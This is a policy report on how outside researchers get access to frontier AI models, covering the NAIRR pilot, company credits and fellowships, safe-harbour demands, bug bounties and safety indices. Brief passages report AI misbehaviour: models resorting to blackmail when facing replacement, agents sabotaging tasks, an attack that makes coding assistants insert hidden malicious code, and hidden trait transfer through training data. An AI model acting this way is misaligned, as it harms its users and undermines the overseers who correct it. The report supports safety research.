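Anthropic and OpenAI each chose which evaluators to give inside access, but under the NAIRR pilot, people outside the company judge applications to use a developer's models. Researchers at almost any US university or nonprofit can apply. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds academic research, launched the pilot in January 2024 with ten other agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations. President Biden's executive order on AI had given the NSF 90 days to do so. According to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*, supporters wanted such a programme because academics often cannot get the computing power AI research needs.

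### How a researcher gets access

Companies and agencies pledge resources to NSF, and the pilot lists them in a catalogue. Some offer supercomputer time, others data, software or credits for a model. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, take applicants through the next steps:

1. The researcher writes a proposal of up to three pages that estimates how much of a resource the project needs.
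2. At least two reviewers assess it, in rounds held about once a month. They consider whether the project fits the pilot's focus areas, whether the method could work, and whether the team has the right experience and really needs the resource.
3. A matching committee assigns the successful proposals to resources. It can change the amount or move a project to a different resource.
4. The researcher hears the result within three months. Setting up access with the provider takes another one to three weeks.
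5. The researcher has up to 12 months to use the resource, files progress reports and must share the results openly.

For closed models, the matching committee, which includes a representative of every provider, makes the final choice. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore leave the first round of selection to outside reviewers but take part in the second. The published procedure gives them no veto. It also does not specify how the committee settles disagreements, or whether a provider can still turn a researcher away while setting up the account.

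Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies. Applicants for a closed model don't have that option, so a researcher who plans to look for flaws in Claude may have to show Anthropic the plan first. A paying customer could run the same study without telling Anthropic.

Developers can also narrow the choice in advance by attaching conditions to their gifts, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. They may get more say in a newer track, Deep Partnerships, in which researchers work closely with a company. Michael and Middelkoop note that topics, deadlines and review times vary by partner. Microsoft Research's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (2025) names finalists for the "grand challenge" awards that Microsoft offers through the pilot, including projects on low-carbon cement, Alzheimer's disease and chip design. It is unclear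 whether Microsoft or outside reviewers picked them. If Microsoft did, these awards are more like the credits that companies hand out themselves.

### The pledges

The developers' pledges, as NSF lists them, differ widely in size and purpose:

| Company | What it pledged | Stated amount | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Credits for its Azure cloud service, with access to advanced models, including OpenAI's | $20 million | None stated |
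| OpenAI | Credits for model access | Up to $1 million | Research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
| OpenAI | Model access or ChatGPT accounts | Up to $250,000 | Applied research and coursework at historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions |
| Anthropic | API access to Claude, with teaching materials on writing prompts | 10 researchers | Projects related to climate change |
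| Google | Licences for its Colab programming notebooks, data tools, and partnership on competitions and red-teaming | None stated | None stated |
| Meta | Collaboration with researchers who study its Llama models | None stated | Llama's licences apply |
| Amazon | Cloud credits for computing, storage and AI services | At least 20 research projects | None stated |

The chip company Nvidia pledged $30 million, more than any of these developers did. Vocareum, which runs online labs for teaching, pledged $2.4 million in notebooks and cloud resources for students, nearly twice OpenAI's maximum. The companies valued their own contributions, so these figures are only a rough guide to how generous each one was.

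Anthropic limited its gift to people who wanted to use Claude on climate problems, which is surprising for a company that describes itself as an AI safety and research company. The gift did nothing for people who wanted to test Claude, even though Anthropic's Jack Clark said in NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* that the pilot would "play a critical role in the development of trustworthy AI". OpenAI reserved most of its money for research that might find flaws in its models.

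The difference between their offers is not enough to conclude that OpenAI wanted scrutiny more than Anthropic did. The pilot's opening themes included healthcare and the environment as well as trustworthy AI, and NSF may have encouraged companies to cover different ones. Anthropic may also have thought that safety researchers could reach it in other ways. The companies also had less than three months to prepare their offers, which favoured things they could provide quickly.

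Meta's pledge added little access, because anyone who accepted the licence could already download Llama's weights. Only Google's pledge mentioned red-teaming, but it didn't specify which models researchers would attack or whether they would get anything beyond the public versions.

### The depth of access

API credits paid for products any customer could buy. NSF lists credits, accounts, licences and technical help, and none of the developers' entries includes an unreleased model for testing, a version without safeguards, or internal records. Microsoft likewise directed researchers to the models in its commercial catalogue. Lockwood describes the contributions of OpenAI and Anthropic as API access to closed models, citing a September 2024 talk by Katie Antypas, who ran NSF's office for research computing.

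OpenAI also promised "next-generation AI technology" to help turn large collections of data into a form that researchers can use. That could have involved a model that was not yet on sale, but its purpose was to process data, and the pledge did not include an invitation for researchers to test the technology itself.

This access falls short even of the lowest level in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, which includes the raw chain of thought and helpful-only versions. The pilot's terms on time and publication are much more generous. A researcher gets up to a year, while external evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under NAIRR Pilot's instructions for the first call, "all project results must be open and publishable", and the published rules don't mention any right for a company to approve a paper. Developers give up little by accepting this because the models are already public,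 so a researcher's findings cannot delay a launch or reveal an unreleased product.

Cloud credits can give researchers deeper access than model credits. With Azure credits, a researcher can rent processors, load a model whose weights are public, and study it with full white-box access. Microsoft's $20 million could therefore fund kinds of safety research that OpenAI credits could not, whatever their value.

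### What the credits cost the giver

OpenAI's two offers add up to at most $1.25 million, or about 0.06% of its annualised revenue for 2023, which Sarah Friar, its finance chief, gives as $2 billion. Microsoft pledged 16 times as much, but its revenue was far more than 16 times OpenAI's, so its pledge was a smaller share of revenue.

OpenAI's contribution probably cost it less than the stated amount. It offered "up to" that amount, so it spends nothing on credits that nobody claims. The credits are also valued at list price, which helps pay for training, staff and any profit as well as the computing behind each answer. OpenAI had already paid to train its models, and researchers' prompts don't add to that cost.

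A simple estimate of OpenAI's cost is the face value of the credits multiplied by the share that researchers use and by the share of the price that covers computing. If both shares were a half, for illustration, the $1.25 million in credits would cost OpenAI about $310,000. The cost could be higher. When a company's servers are full, free use displaces paying customers, so the credits cost it close to their list price. The company also loses a sale if the researcher would otherwise have paid. But a researcher who builds a project around GPT-4o may keep paying for it after the credits run out.

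The same credits can be worth a lot to an academic. Michael and Middelkoop show a sample request from a team that wants to add GPT-4o to a public data service. The team expects to use 50 million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and 75 million output tokens a month. At the list prices in the request, the input would cost $250 a month and the output $1,125, or $16,500 a year in total, although the team put the total at $16,000. OpenAI's $1 million for safety research would support about 60 projects of that size.

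The credits don't pay for researchers' time, however. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the pilot provides only infrastructure and expects applicants to have other funding for the research itself. The credits are therefore of little use to a safety researcher without a grant.

OpenAI's pledge is weak evidence that the company valued outside research, because the company gave up so little. Outsiders would have learned nothing about its unreleased models even from a much larger gift of the same kind.

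### What researchers did with it

The pilot's first call favoured projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", such as testing AI systems or making them harder to attack, but the developers' models were not yet available. Reviewers approved about 50 projects, and FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reports that the pilot did not have the resources for all of them. The 35 that went ahead received time on advanced computers, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). They included projects on AI safety and on detecting deepfakes.

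Researchers could apply for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from the second call in May 2024, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC 2024). By then the pilot had broadened. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a notice from the computing facility at Argonne National Laboratory, lists 13 focus areas for that call, including research on AI safety, reliability, security and privacy. OpenAI's credits for safety research thus became available just as the pilot stopped giving such research priority. By September 2025 the list had shrunk to six areas and no longer included the word "safety", though the first area still included "AI interpretability, security and trust".

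The pilot grew quickly. It had made more than 150 awards by about October 2024, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students by early 2026. These totals cover every kind of resource, so they do not show what share of projects used a closed model or how much of OpenAI's $1.25 million researchers spent. The pilot's website lists the resources each project received, so someone could count the awards that included OpenAI or Anthropic. But that count would not show how many of their awarded credits researchers used.

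Researchers may have wanted computing more than closed models. The September 2025 slides list OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as still available, 16 months after researchers could first apply for them, but the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Nvidia as "on pause". The pilot had warned that it might withdraw resources once projects had claimed them all, which could explain the pauses. But OpenAI and Anthropic may also have added to their contributions, and the cloud companies may have paused for other reasons. Google's entry on NSF's list of pledges does not mention its cloud service, so the list probably leaves out some of what companies gave.

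One project that did use OpenAI's models searched for energy-storage materials and was unrelated to safety. Bates's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes the University of Michigan team behind it, which combined the models with Azure and Nvidia's cloud.

The safety and security research that NSF highlights ran on the pilot's supercomputers instead:

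- A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code while their work still looked normal. NSF reports that the team found a new kind of risk, in which the attack targets the AI system itself rather than the software it writes.
- Doctoral students at the University of Utah used the DeltaAI supercomputer to check whether language models remain accurate and trustworthy after compression, which makes them cheaper to run.
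- The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University uses DeltaAI to let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models.

The Northeastern project needs access to a model's internals, which API credits don't provide. NSF gives only selected examples, so some researchers may well have used OpenAI's credits to study safety. But the best-documented safety work in the pilot depended on public computers, and OpenAI's contribution to that work is hard to find.

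### The pilot in 2026

NSF planned the pilot to last two years, but it was still running in September 2026, when NSF announced a permanent operations centre to take over its administration. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will run the portal, train users and continue to work with companies. The pilot had supported more than 800 research projects by the time of the announcement.

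NAIRR still has no permanent basis in law, though a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to give it one. A permanent NAIRR could buy more computers with public money, but it would need the developers' agreement to offer researchers more than the public versions of closed models.

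## What do the companies' own credit programmes and fellowships offer?

Researchers can apply directly to a developer instead of going through the NAIRR pilot. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have given academics credits for their models or cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic also run fellowships, in which an outsider spends several months on a safety project with a mentor from the company. Far more people can apply for these programmes than for a testing contract, but the developer decides who gets in, and most participants work with models that anyone can buy.

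### The credit programmes

The four companies publish these terms:

| Programme | Award | Who can apply | Topics | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000, valid for a year | Researchers at academic or research organisations, and nonprofits that do research | Alignment, fairness, misuse, robustness, social impact and others | Every three months |
| Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program | $1,000, rarely more | Researchers who study AI safety and alignment | Those Anthropic considers "high priority" | Monthly |
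| Google's Gemini Academic Program | Not stated | Academic staff and PhD students | Evaluation, scientific discovery, robotics, reasoning and others | Monthly |
| Microsoft's call of autumn 2023 | Up to $20,000, valid for about four months | Academics | Evaluation and risk, effects on people, scientific discovery | One round |

According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, reviewers check whether a proposal fits the programme's priorities and whether the applicant is genuine. OpenAI particularly wants to help early-stage researchers with little money. Among other questions, it invites them to study how its models work "mechanistically", but they can hardly do this with credits alone, since credits don't let them inspect the models' internals.

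Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) reports that the company sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. Anthropic can reject any of them and does not explain its decisions. The page does not say how many awards it makes. If Anthropic approved 100 a month, the credits would be worth $1.2 million a year at list price, close to OpenAI's maximum pledge to the NAIRR pilot.

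Anthropic's programme covers only its standard models. The company reserves unreleased ones for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". It used to be more open with researchers. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* dates its access for selected safety researchers to 2022, before Claude was on sale. Today's successful applicants save $1,000 on models already on sale. In special cases Anthropic also lets researchers use retired models at the normal price, which helps anyone who wants to repeat an old experiment.

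Google offers academics credits and higher rate limits, which let them send more requests in a given time. It grants and removes both at its own discretion. In an earlier version of its page *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*, which had Gemini 2.0 in its sample code, Google also told researchers that they could fine-tune models and read word probabilities. Neither feature appears in a copy of the page that Tech Dev Notes (2026) saved in June. Google may still offer these two forms of grey-box access for some models, but by then it had stopped advertising them to academics. A separate Google scheme gave PhD students up to $1,000 in cloud credits.

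Microsoft offered the largest awards, but *Accelerate Foundation Models Research* (2023) gave academics only 19 days to submit a proposal. Those Microsoft chose could send prompts to GPT-4, fine-tune older GPT-3 models and use Meta's open Llama 2. Microsoft's *Announcing recipients of the AFMR Minority Serving Institutions grant* describes the programme as part of the company's pledge to support President Biden's executive order on AI. The order may be why Microsoft continued the programme, but it cannot be why Microsoft started it, because the call for proposals opened in August 2023 and Biden signed the order in October.

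Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* describes a programme that has since ended. Microsoft's *Agentic AI Research and Innovation* describes the successor programme, which consists of 12 university projects, each paired with a Microsoft researcher. About five directly concern the safety or security of AI agents, and the rest include work on robots and supply chains. Microsoft does not state what the universities receive.

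Developers also give free access to academics who want to use AI in their own fields. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that OpenAI will let 100,000 researchers use its most advanced public models through 2027, mainly for science and mathematics. Anthropic has a separate credit programme for scientific projects, with a focus on biology. A safety researcher could learn something from a free ChatGPT account, but would need API credits for systematic tests, because typing the same question thousands of times is impractical.

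### What $1,000 buys

The number of tests a researcher can run is the award divided by the cost of one test, which depends on how much text the model reads and writes. Michael and Middelkoop's sample request for GPT-4o used prices of $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones can cost more or less. If the price doubles, the same award covers half as many tests.

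| Test | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost of one run | Runs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question and answer | 500 | 500 | $0.01 | 100,000 |
| Question with long reasoning before the answer | 500 | 10,500 | $0.16 | 6,250 |
| Agent task of 100 steps | 5,000,000 | 50,000 | $25.75 | 38 |

The agent task costs so much because the model rereads the record of its earlier steps before each new one. The example assumes that the model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 500 at each step. Developers often charge less for text that a model has just read, so the real number of runs could be a few times higher.

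If the questions are short, $1,000 in credits buys many replies. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, 100,000 replies should contain about ten examples. A second model could look for them by grading the replies, but if it read every question and answer and wrote a brief verdict at the same prices, it would use up more than a third of the award. The credits are still enough for a decent study of bias, factual errors or how wording affects a model's answers.

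Credits worth $1,000 are not enough for a convincing study of agents. If an agent sabotages its task in 7.5% of runs, a tester who watches 38 runs still has about a one in twenty chance of seeing no sabotage. Splitting those runs between two models to compare them would leave only 19 for each. This is a serious limitation in 2026, because the misbehaviour in METR's Frontier Risk Report and in the Hugging Face attack came from agents on long tasks. During their six days at OpenAI, METR's investigators used credits at an average rate of $1,000 every 22 minutes.

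Credits can't pay volunteers, so a researcher who wants to measure whether a model helps novices in a laboratory needs another source of money. Credits also don't give researchers access to a model without its safeguards.

### Usage rules and suspended accounts

Researchers with credits have to follow the same usage rules as other customers. This matters a great deal to someone studying jailbreaks, whose work consists of asking for things the rules forbid, but rarely to someone counting factual errors.

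Anthropic warns applicants that its Trust & Safety team will act whenever an organisation's prompts reach its thresholds for violations. A diligent researcher may reach them sooner than a criminal, who needs only one harmful answer and can hide the request among ordinary ones. Anthropic also advises research programmes to put all members on a single account. If it enforces the thresholds as described, the whole group could lose access because of one member's jailbreaking.

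There are two ways around this. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption through an internal process, though critics of the company are less likely to have such a contact. Researchers who focus on jailbreaks can apply to the company's bug bounty, which rewards people who find them.

OpenAI's programme has the same tension. It invites proposals on how people could misuse its models and on red-teaming methods, then reminds applicants that its usage policies still apply. A safety researcher whose account OpenAI suspends can appeal through the help centre if they believe the company made a mistake. But a researcher who deliberately drew out forbidden text did break the rules, so an appeal that claims a mistake is poorly suited to their case.

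A graduate student can be banned for a prompt that an external evaluator under contract would send as part of the job. Evaluators face much less of this risk, since OpenAI gave some of them GPT-5 without its safeguards.

### The request for a safe harbour

In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith research. They wanted a legal and technical "safe harbour", under which companies would not sue or ban researchers for testing their products responsibly. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) names OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and Midjourney among the companies addressed. The signatories included Percy Liang of Stanford and the journalist Julia Angwin.

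The letter's organisers had found that the companies' own terms hindered research into such flaws. Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* explains that six developers' terms of service often prohibited this research, and that a company could enforce them by suspending accounts. The terms were meant to deter malicious users but made no exception for anyone else. ARVA, an organisation with a member who co-wrote the letter, says the letter also included a request for more equitable access, since protection is of limited use to people who have no access.

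The proposal was modelled on computer security. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, people who look for flaws in ordinary software have voluntary promises from companies, established customs for reporting flaws, and some legal protection from the US Department of Justice. AI safety researchers had nothing comparable, even though the companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) judged that few companies had kept this promise. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few gave safety researchers any concrete protection.

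The comparison with software is weaker when a model's answer is itself dangerous. Someone who finds a security flaw in a banking app can usually demonstrate it without stealing money, but someone who gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious has already obtained dangerous information. Criminals could also claim to be researchers, and a company cannot easily tell the two apart by their prompts. These are good reasons to exclude work on biological weapons from a safe harbour, or to allow it only under supervision, but not to leave a study of racial bias or leaked personal data without protection.

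The programme rules are the clearest evidence of how OpenAI and Anthropic have responded in practice. Anthropic substantially revised its programme four months after the letter, and OpenAI reopened an updated version of its own in February 2025. Neither company links the changes to the letter, and neither programme's published terms exempt researchers from the usage rules. Anthropic's explanation is that it has to keep a free, high-volume programme sustainable and its systems safe. Nobody can properly vet thousands of applicants a week for a $1,000 award, but Anthropic could rely on somebody else's vetting. For example, the NAIRR pilot's reviewers already check a team's experience and methods, and a developer could exempt the projects they approve from its usage rules.

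Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (October 2024) made a longer list of requests, and companies have since met only some of them. Researchers can get subsidised API access, which was the first request. Anthropic partly meets the request for stable model versions by letting researchers use retired models. Mozilla also wanted a fast track for researchers' appeals, but OpenAI sends them to the ordinary help centre. By 2026 the companies had therefore done more to lower the cost of research than to protect researchers.

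Researchers who find a jailbreak also get less formal recognition than those who find a software flaw. An OpenAI policy promises credit to people who report security vulnerabilities, but it excludes jailbreaks and other flaws in a model's behaviour, which it directs to separate channels.

### OpenAI's grants and fellowship

OpenAI made its most generous offer to outside safety researchers in December 2023, when it announced the $10 million *Superalignment Fast Grants* with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The grants were for research on how people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could receive between $100,000 and $2 million each. Graduate students could receive $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs.

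At those sizes, the fund could pay for between five and 100 projects. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post, *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, claimed that at least half the money came from Schmidt's philanthropy. If that is right, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million. Among other topics, OpenAI wanted to fund research on whether a weak supervisor, such as a human, could train a much stronger model.

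The grants came from OpenAI's superalignment team, which no longer exists. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that a New Yorker investigation found OpenAI had dissolved this team and another that worked on preparing for advanced AI. The company had also dropped safety from the list of its most significant activities in its tax filings.

OpenAI announced a new Safety Fellowship on 6 April 2026, hours after that investigation appeared. The company could hardly have designed a five-month programme in a few hours, so the article affected at most the timing of the announcement. That timing looks like an attempt to change the subject, and may well have been one.

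The fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI (2026) provides a monthly stipend, computing support, API credits and mentors, and expects each fellow to produce a substantial result such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Fellows can work remotely or at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Priority areas include safety evaluation, the oversight of agents and severe misuse. The announcement does not state the stipend's amount or the number of places.

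Fellows in OpenAI's programme "will not have internal system access". They may get good advice from a mentor who uses OpenAI's unreleased models every day, but they cannot examine those models themselves. Apollo's staff could examine them from November, under their agreement with OpenAI.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic's fellowship is older, larger and better documented. Anthropic planned it as a pilot in which 10 to 15 people would work full-time for six months from March 2025. Fellows would not be Anthropic employees. Its main reasons were that the field needed more researchers and that about a dozen recent projects with outsiders had shown that newcomers could speed up the company's own safety work.

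By autumn 2026 more than 200 people had taken part, and Anthropic had shortened the fellowship to four months. Each fellow gets a stipend, close mentoring and about $15,000 a month for computing. The computing money comes to about $60,000 over a fellowship, equal to 60 of the company's standard credit awards. At the prices in the example above, one standard award pays for 38 runs of the agent task, while a fellow's computing money would pay for about 2,300, enough to detect fairly rare misbehaviour.

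More than 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship. Anthropic earlier advertised that over 80% had produced papers. The programme may have become less productive as it grew, but recent fellows have also had less time to publish, and the earlier figure may include papers that were finished but not published.

According to the same advertisement, fellows mainly use open-source models and public APIs. The published terms do not promise access to unreleased versions of Claude, and several well-known results did not need it. In one project, fellows put 16 leading models from different companies in simulated offices where they could read sensitive email and send messages. Some models from several companies resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict over goals. Other fellows found that a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated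 data. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference, provided that both had started from the same base model.

Some of the work also helps Anthropic directly. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks from only a few examples, and the company made it a key part of the safeguards on its more dangerous models. Over 35% of past fellows have joined Anthropic full-time, so the programme also helps the company recruit.

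### Who picks the people and the questions

A developer that selects both the researchers and their topics may avoid topics it finds uncomfortable, but for credits this is only a modest problem. Anthropic points out that anyone it turns down can buy the same access, and a researcher with $1,000 from a university can run the study that the company rejected. The developer's choice of topics does the most harm where nobody else will fund the research, which is why the NAIRR pilot's outside reviewers are valuable.

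The objection is stronger for the fellowships. Anthropic's mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor's help. Mentors have good reasons to suggest questions that are important and feasible in four months, and newcomers to the field probably benefit from that judgement. But a fellow who wanted to find out whether Anthropic had rushed its safety tests would need a mentor willing to pitch the idea, and company records that the programme does not offer. Fellows who hope for a job at Anthropic also have a reason not to pursue such a question.

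The selection is more likely to bias which questions fellows ask than what answers they report, so it is not a reason to distrust their findings about models. Evidence of blackmail by AI agents is awkward for every company that sells such agents, and outsiders with enough money can repeat an experiment on public models.

Researchers on credits are freer to publish than most external evaluators. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes papers about its API and does not ask to approve them first. It does ask researchers to report safety and security problems immediately, and says it may take "appropriate actions" when a publication concerns security or misuse. Those actions could mean fixing the flaw or suspending the person who found it, and a researcher without an agreement cannot know in advance. Anthropic's credit page sets no conditions on publication. Both fellowships aim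 for public results, but a fellow normally works with a company mentor throughout, which gives the company an informal influence that it lacks over credit holders.

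## Which developers gave less, and which kinds of access were rarely given?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have each used all four channels in some form. Other developers have used fewer, and a few appear in none. The table marks an arrangement as "documented" if a named agreement or programme let outsiders test or study models. "Partial" means the arrangement was narrow, unfinished or mostly about something else, such as cloud computing.

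| Developer | Government institutes | External evaluators | NAIRR pilot | Own credits or fellowships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Documented: US agreement, 2024; US and UK tests of GPT-5.5, 2026 | Documented: four embedded pilots, November 2026 | Documented: model credits, 2024 | Documented: credits, 2025; fellowship, 2026 |
| Anthropic | Documented: US agreement, 2024; UK tests of Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 | Documented: METR embedded, October 2026 | Partial: Claude for 10 climate researchers, 2024 | Documented: fellowship, 2025; credits, 2026 |
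| Google DeepMind | Documented: US agreement, May 2026 | Documented: tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | Partial: software and data tools, 2024 | Documented: academic credits, 2026 |
| Meta | Partial: voluntary US framework, August 2026 | Documented: tests of Muse Spark, 2026 | Partial: help with Llama research, 2024 | Not found |
| Microsoft | Documented: US and UK agreements, May 2026 | Partial: Apollo partnership starting, 2024 | Documented: $20 million in credits, 2024 | Documented: academic awards, 2023 |
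| Amazon | Not found | Partial: Apollo partnership starting, 2024 | Partial: cloud credits, 2024 | Not found |
| xAI | Documented: US agreement, May 2026 | Not found for Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Not found | Not found |
| Mistral | Not found since the talks of 2023 | Not found, June 2026 | Not found | Not found |
| DeepSeek | Not found | Not found, June 2026 | Not found | Not found |
| Z.ai (China) | Not found | None, by its own account, 2026 | Not found | Not found |

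"Not found" means that no arrangement had been found by the date given, or by early December 2026 where there is no date. It does not mean that the company refused. The entries for company programmes are the least certain, because these programmes can be small and little reported, and a longer search might well find some.

Z.ai is the only company in the table with a clear "no". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it had not commissioned any independent testing of its best model before release. That isn't quite a refusal, since nobody may have asked for access. Meta came closer to refusing in June 2026, when it was the only major US developer that had not agreed to federal review. Outsiders sometimes decline too. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.5, but METR chose not to evaluate the model directly because it was short of staff and already had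 a longer project with the company.

The NAIRR pilot serves US researchers, and the two institutes are American and British, so we shouldn't expect French or Chinese developers in those columns. METR or Apollo could work with a company anywhere, so gaps in the evaluators column are more informative. xAI stands out in that column because it is an American company with a CAISI agreement, yet it named no outside tester in its documentation for Grok 4.1.

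### What the two indices measure

The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Amazon and Microsoft were not among the nine. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas. Each expert chose how much weight to give the indicators within an area, and the institute averaged the experts' grades.

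The experts graded whole areas, so no company has a separate grade for outside testing. The closest grade is for "risk assessment", where three of the six indicators concern outsiders: outside testing before release, independent review of the company's own tests, and rewards for people who report flaws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba failed. Support for outside researchers is one of four indicators in another area, "existential safety", where OpenAI and Anthropic got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the rest an F.

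The evidence behind the grades is more useful than the grades. For the four developers with documented testing, it gives these terms:

| Term | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers named | Seven organisations | UK AISI | Three organisations | Eight organisations |
| Deepest model access | Helpful-only version, with chain of thought if needed | Unreleased version with full chain of thought | Filters off in the tester's field | Helpful-only version |
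| Longest test | Two to three weeks | Not stated | Two to three weeks | Not stated |
| Publication | Approval needed for pre-release results | Allowed after review and possible redaction | Google's own summary | Not stated |
| Done before wide internal use | No | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

No company did best on every measure. OpenAI named more testers than Anthropic or Google, but they finished after its staff were using the model widely. Meta let its testers finish before wide internal use. Google gave testers about as long as OpenAI did, but kept the final say over what was published about their findings. Anthropic named one outside tester, and one of the experts complained of its "minimal external footprint". METR moved into Anthropic's offices about four months later, so a grade from June is a poor guide to how much access the company gave in December.

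Counting testers can also mislead, because some may have ties to the developer. The survey asked for organisations without financial or governance ties to the company, and Meta's list included Scale AI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) mentions a "major acquisition" of Scale AI by Meta in the preceding year. OpenAI described only METR and the two government institutes as free of both financial ties and commercial dependence.

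The institute found no third party that had checked any of the nine companies' own safety tests of their flagship models. It also could not verify the companies' survey answers, so the table relies largely on their own accounts.

Bug bounties are a form of access open to people without a testing contract, and their terms vary a good deal:

- Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many questions. The programme is private, and participants sign a non-disclosure agreement.
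- OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak to defeat all five of its biological test questions on GPT-5.5. It ran the scheme for two months in 2026, also under a non-disclosure agreement.
- Google pays up to $20,000, lets almost anyone take part, and leaves the timing of publication to the researcher, who should warn the company first.
- xAI pays for ordinary security flaws but excludes the model's behaviour and AI safety.

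The institute found no public scheme at Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Google's scheme has the lowest maximum of the three that cover model behaviour, but its terms are the best for a researcher who wants the public to know about a flaw.

The transparency index by Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, only about nine of which concern outside access. These include whether a company discloses how researchers can get credits, who tested the model before release, and its policy on suing good-faith researchers. Most of the nine reward disclosure rather than the amount of access given, so a company that publishes strict terms can earn a point missed by one that gives more access but doesn't publish its terms.

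Anthropic earned every point that OpenAI did on the access indicators, except those for a public bug bounty and a policy on keeping data. The experts on the 2026 index placed OpenAI slightly ahead on risk assessment, partly for its range of outside testers. These results are compatible because the first index measures what a company discloses, while the 2026 index also covers what it does.

xAI's total of 14 out of 100 was the joint lowest, but totals are a weak measure of access, since most of the points are for matters such as training data and energy use. They also depend on effort. Companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than those whose practices Wan and colleagues had to look up. xAI was one of the companies they had to look up, and it did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026 either. Declining to fill in a form is a small choice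 about openness, but it can make a company's testing look thinner than it is.

### Publishing the weights instead

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta have published the weights of important models, which gives outsiders much of the access that evaluators have to request from closed developers. Anyone with enough computing power can retrain such a model, read its internal activity or remove its refusals. The developer does not choose the researchers, watch their tests or approve their papers. A downloaded copy never changes, so another team can repeat an experiment years later, whereas a closed developer may update or withdraw its model.

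Outsiders can therefore learn more about DeepSeek's models than its nearly empty row in the first table suggests. For example, a doctoral student can examine a published DeepSeek model more deeply than Apollo Research could examine GPT-5.5 before its release.

Published weights do not show how the developer made the model or uses it. A researcher with DeepSeek's weights cannot tell which training data gave the model a dangerous skill, or whether the company is running a more capable version internally. Among companies with open flagship models, Wan and colleagues found that IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, averaged 81 out of 100 for transparency, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Companies evidently decide whether to release weights separately from whether to disclose how they make and use their models.

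When a developer publishes a model's weights, outside researchers also get them at the same time as everyone else, including people who want to misuse the model. If a researcher then finds something alarming, the developer cannot take back the copies. Testing before release and publishing the weights therefore solve different problems, and a developer could do both. OpenAI came close with its gpt-oss models when it asked outside reviewers to check its own tests before it published the weights.

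Meta has become less open. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models were safer because many people could examine them. A year later he wrote that the company would have to be "careabout what [it] chooses to open source", as the Future of Life Institute records. Meta's Muse Spark is closed, and eight organisations tested it, far fewer than could download Llama.

### What closed developers rarely gave

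The institute's survey asked companies to report the deepest access that any outside tester had. The two highest answers on its scale were fine-tuning without safety checks and direct access to a model's activations or weights. OpenAI, Google and Meta all chose lower answers. Access to data, logs, people and unreleased models is also rare.

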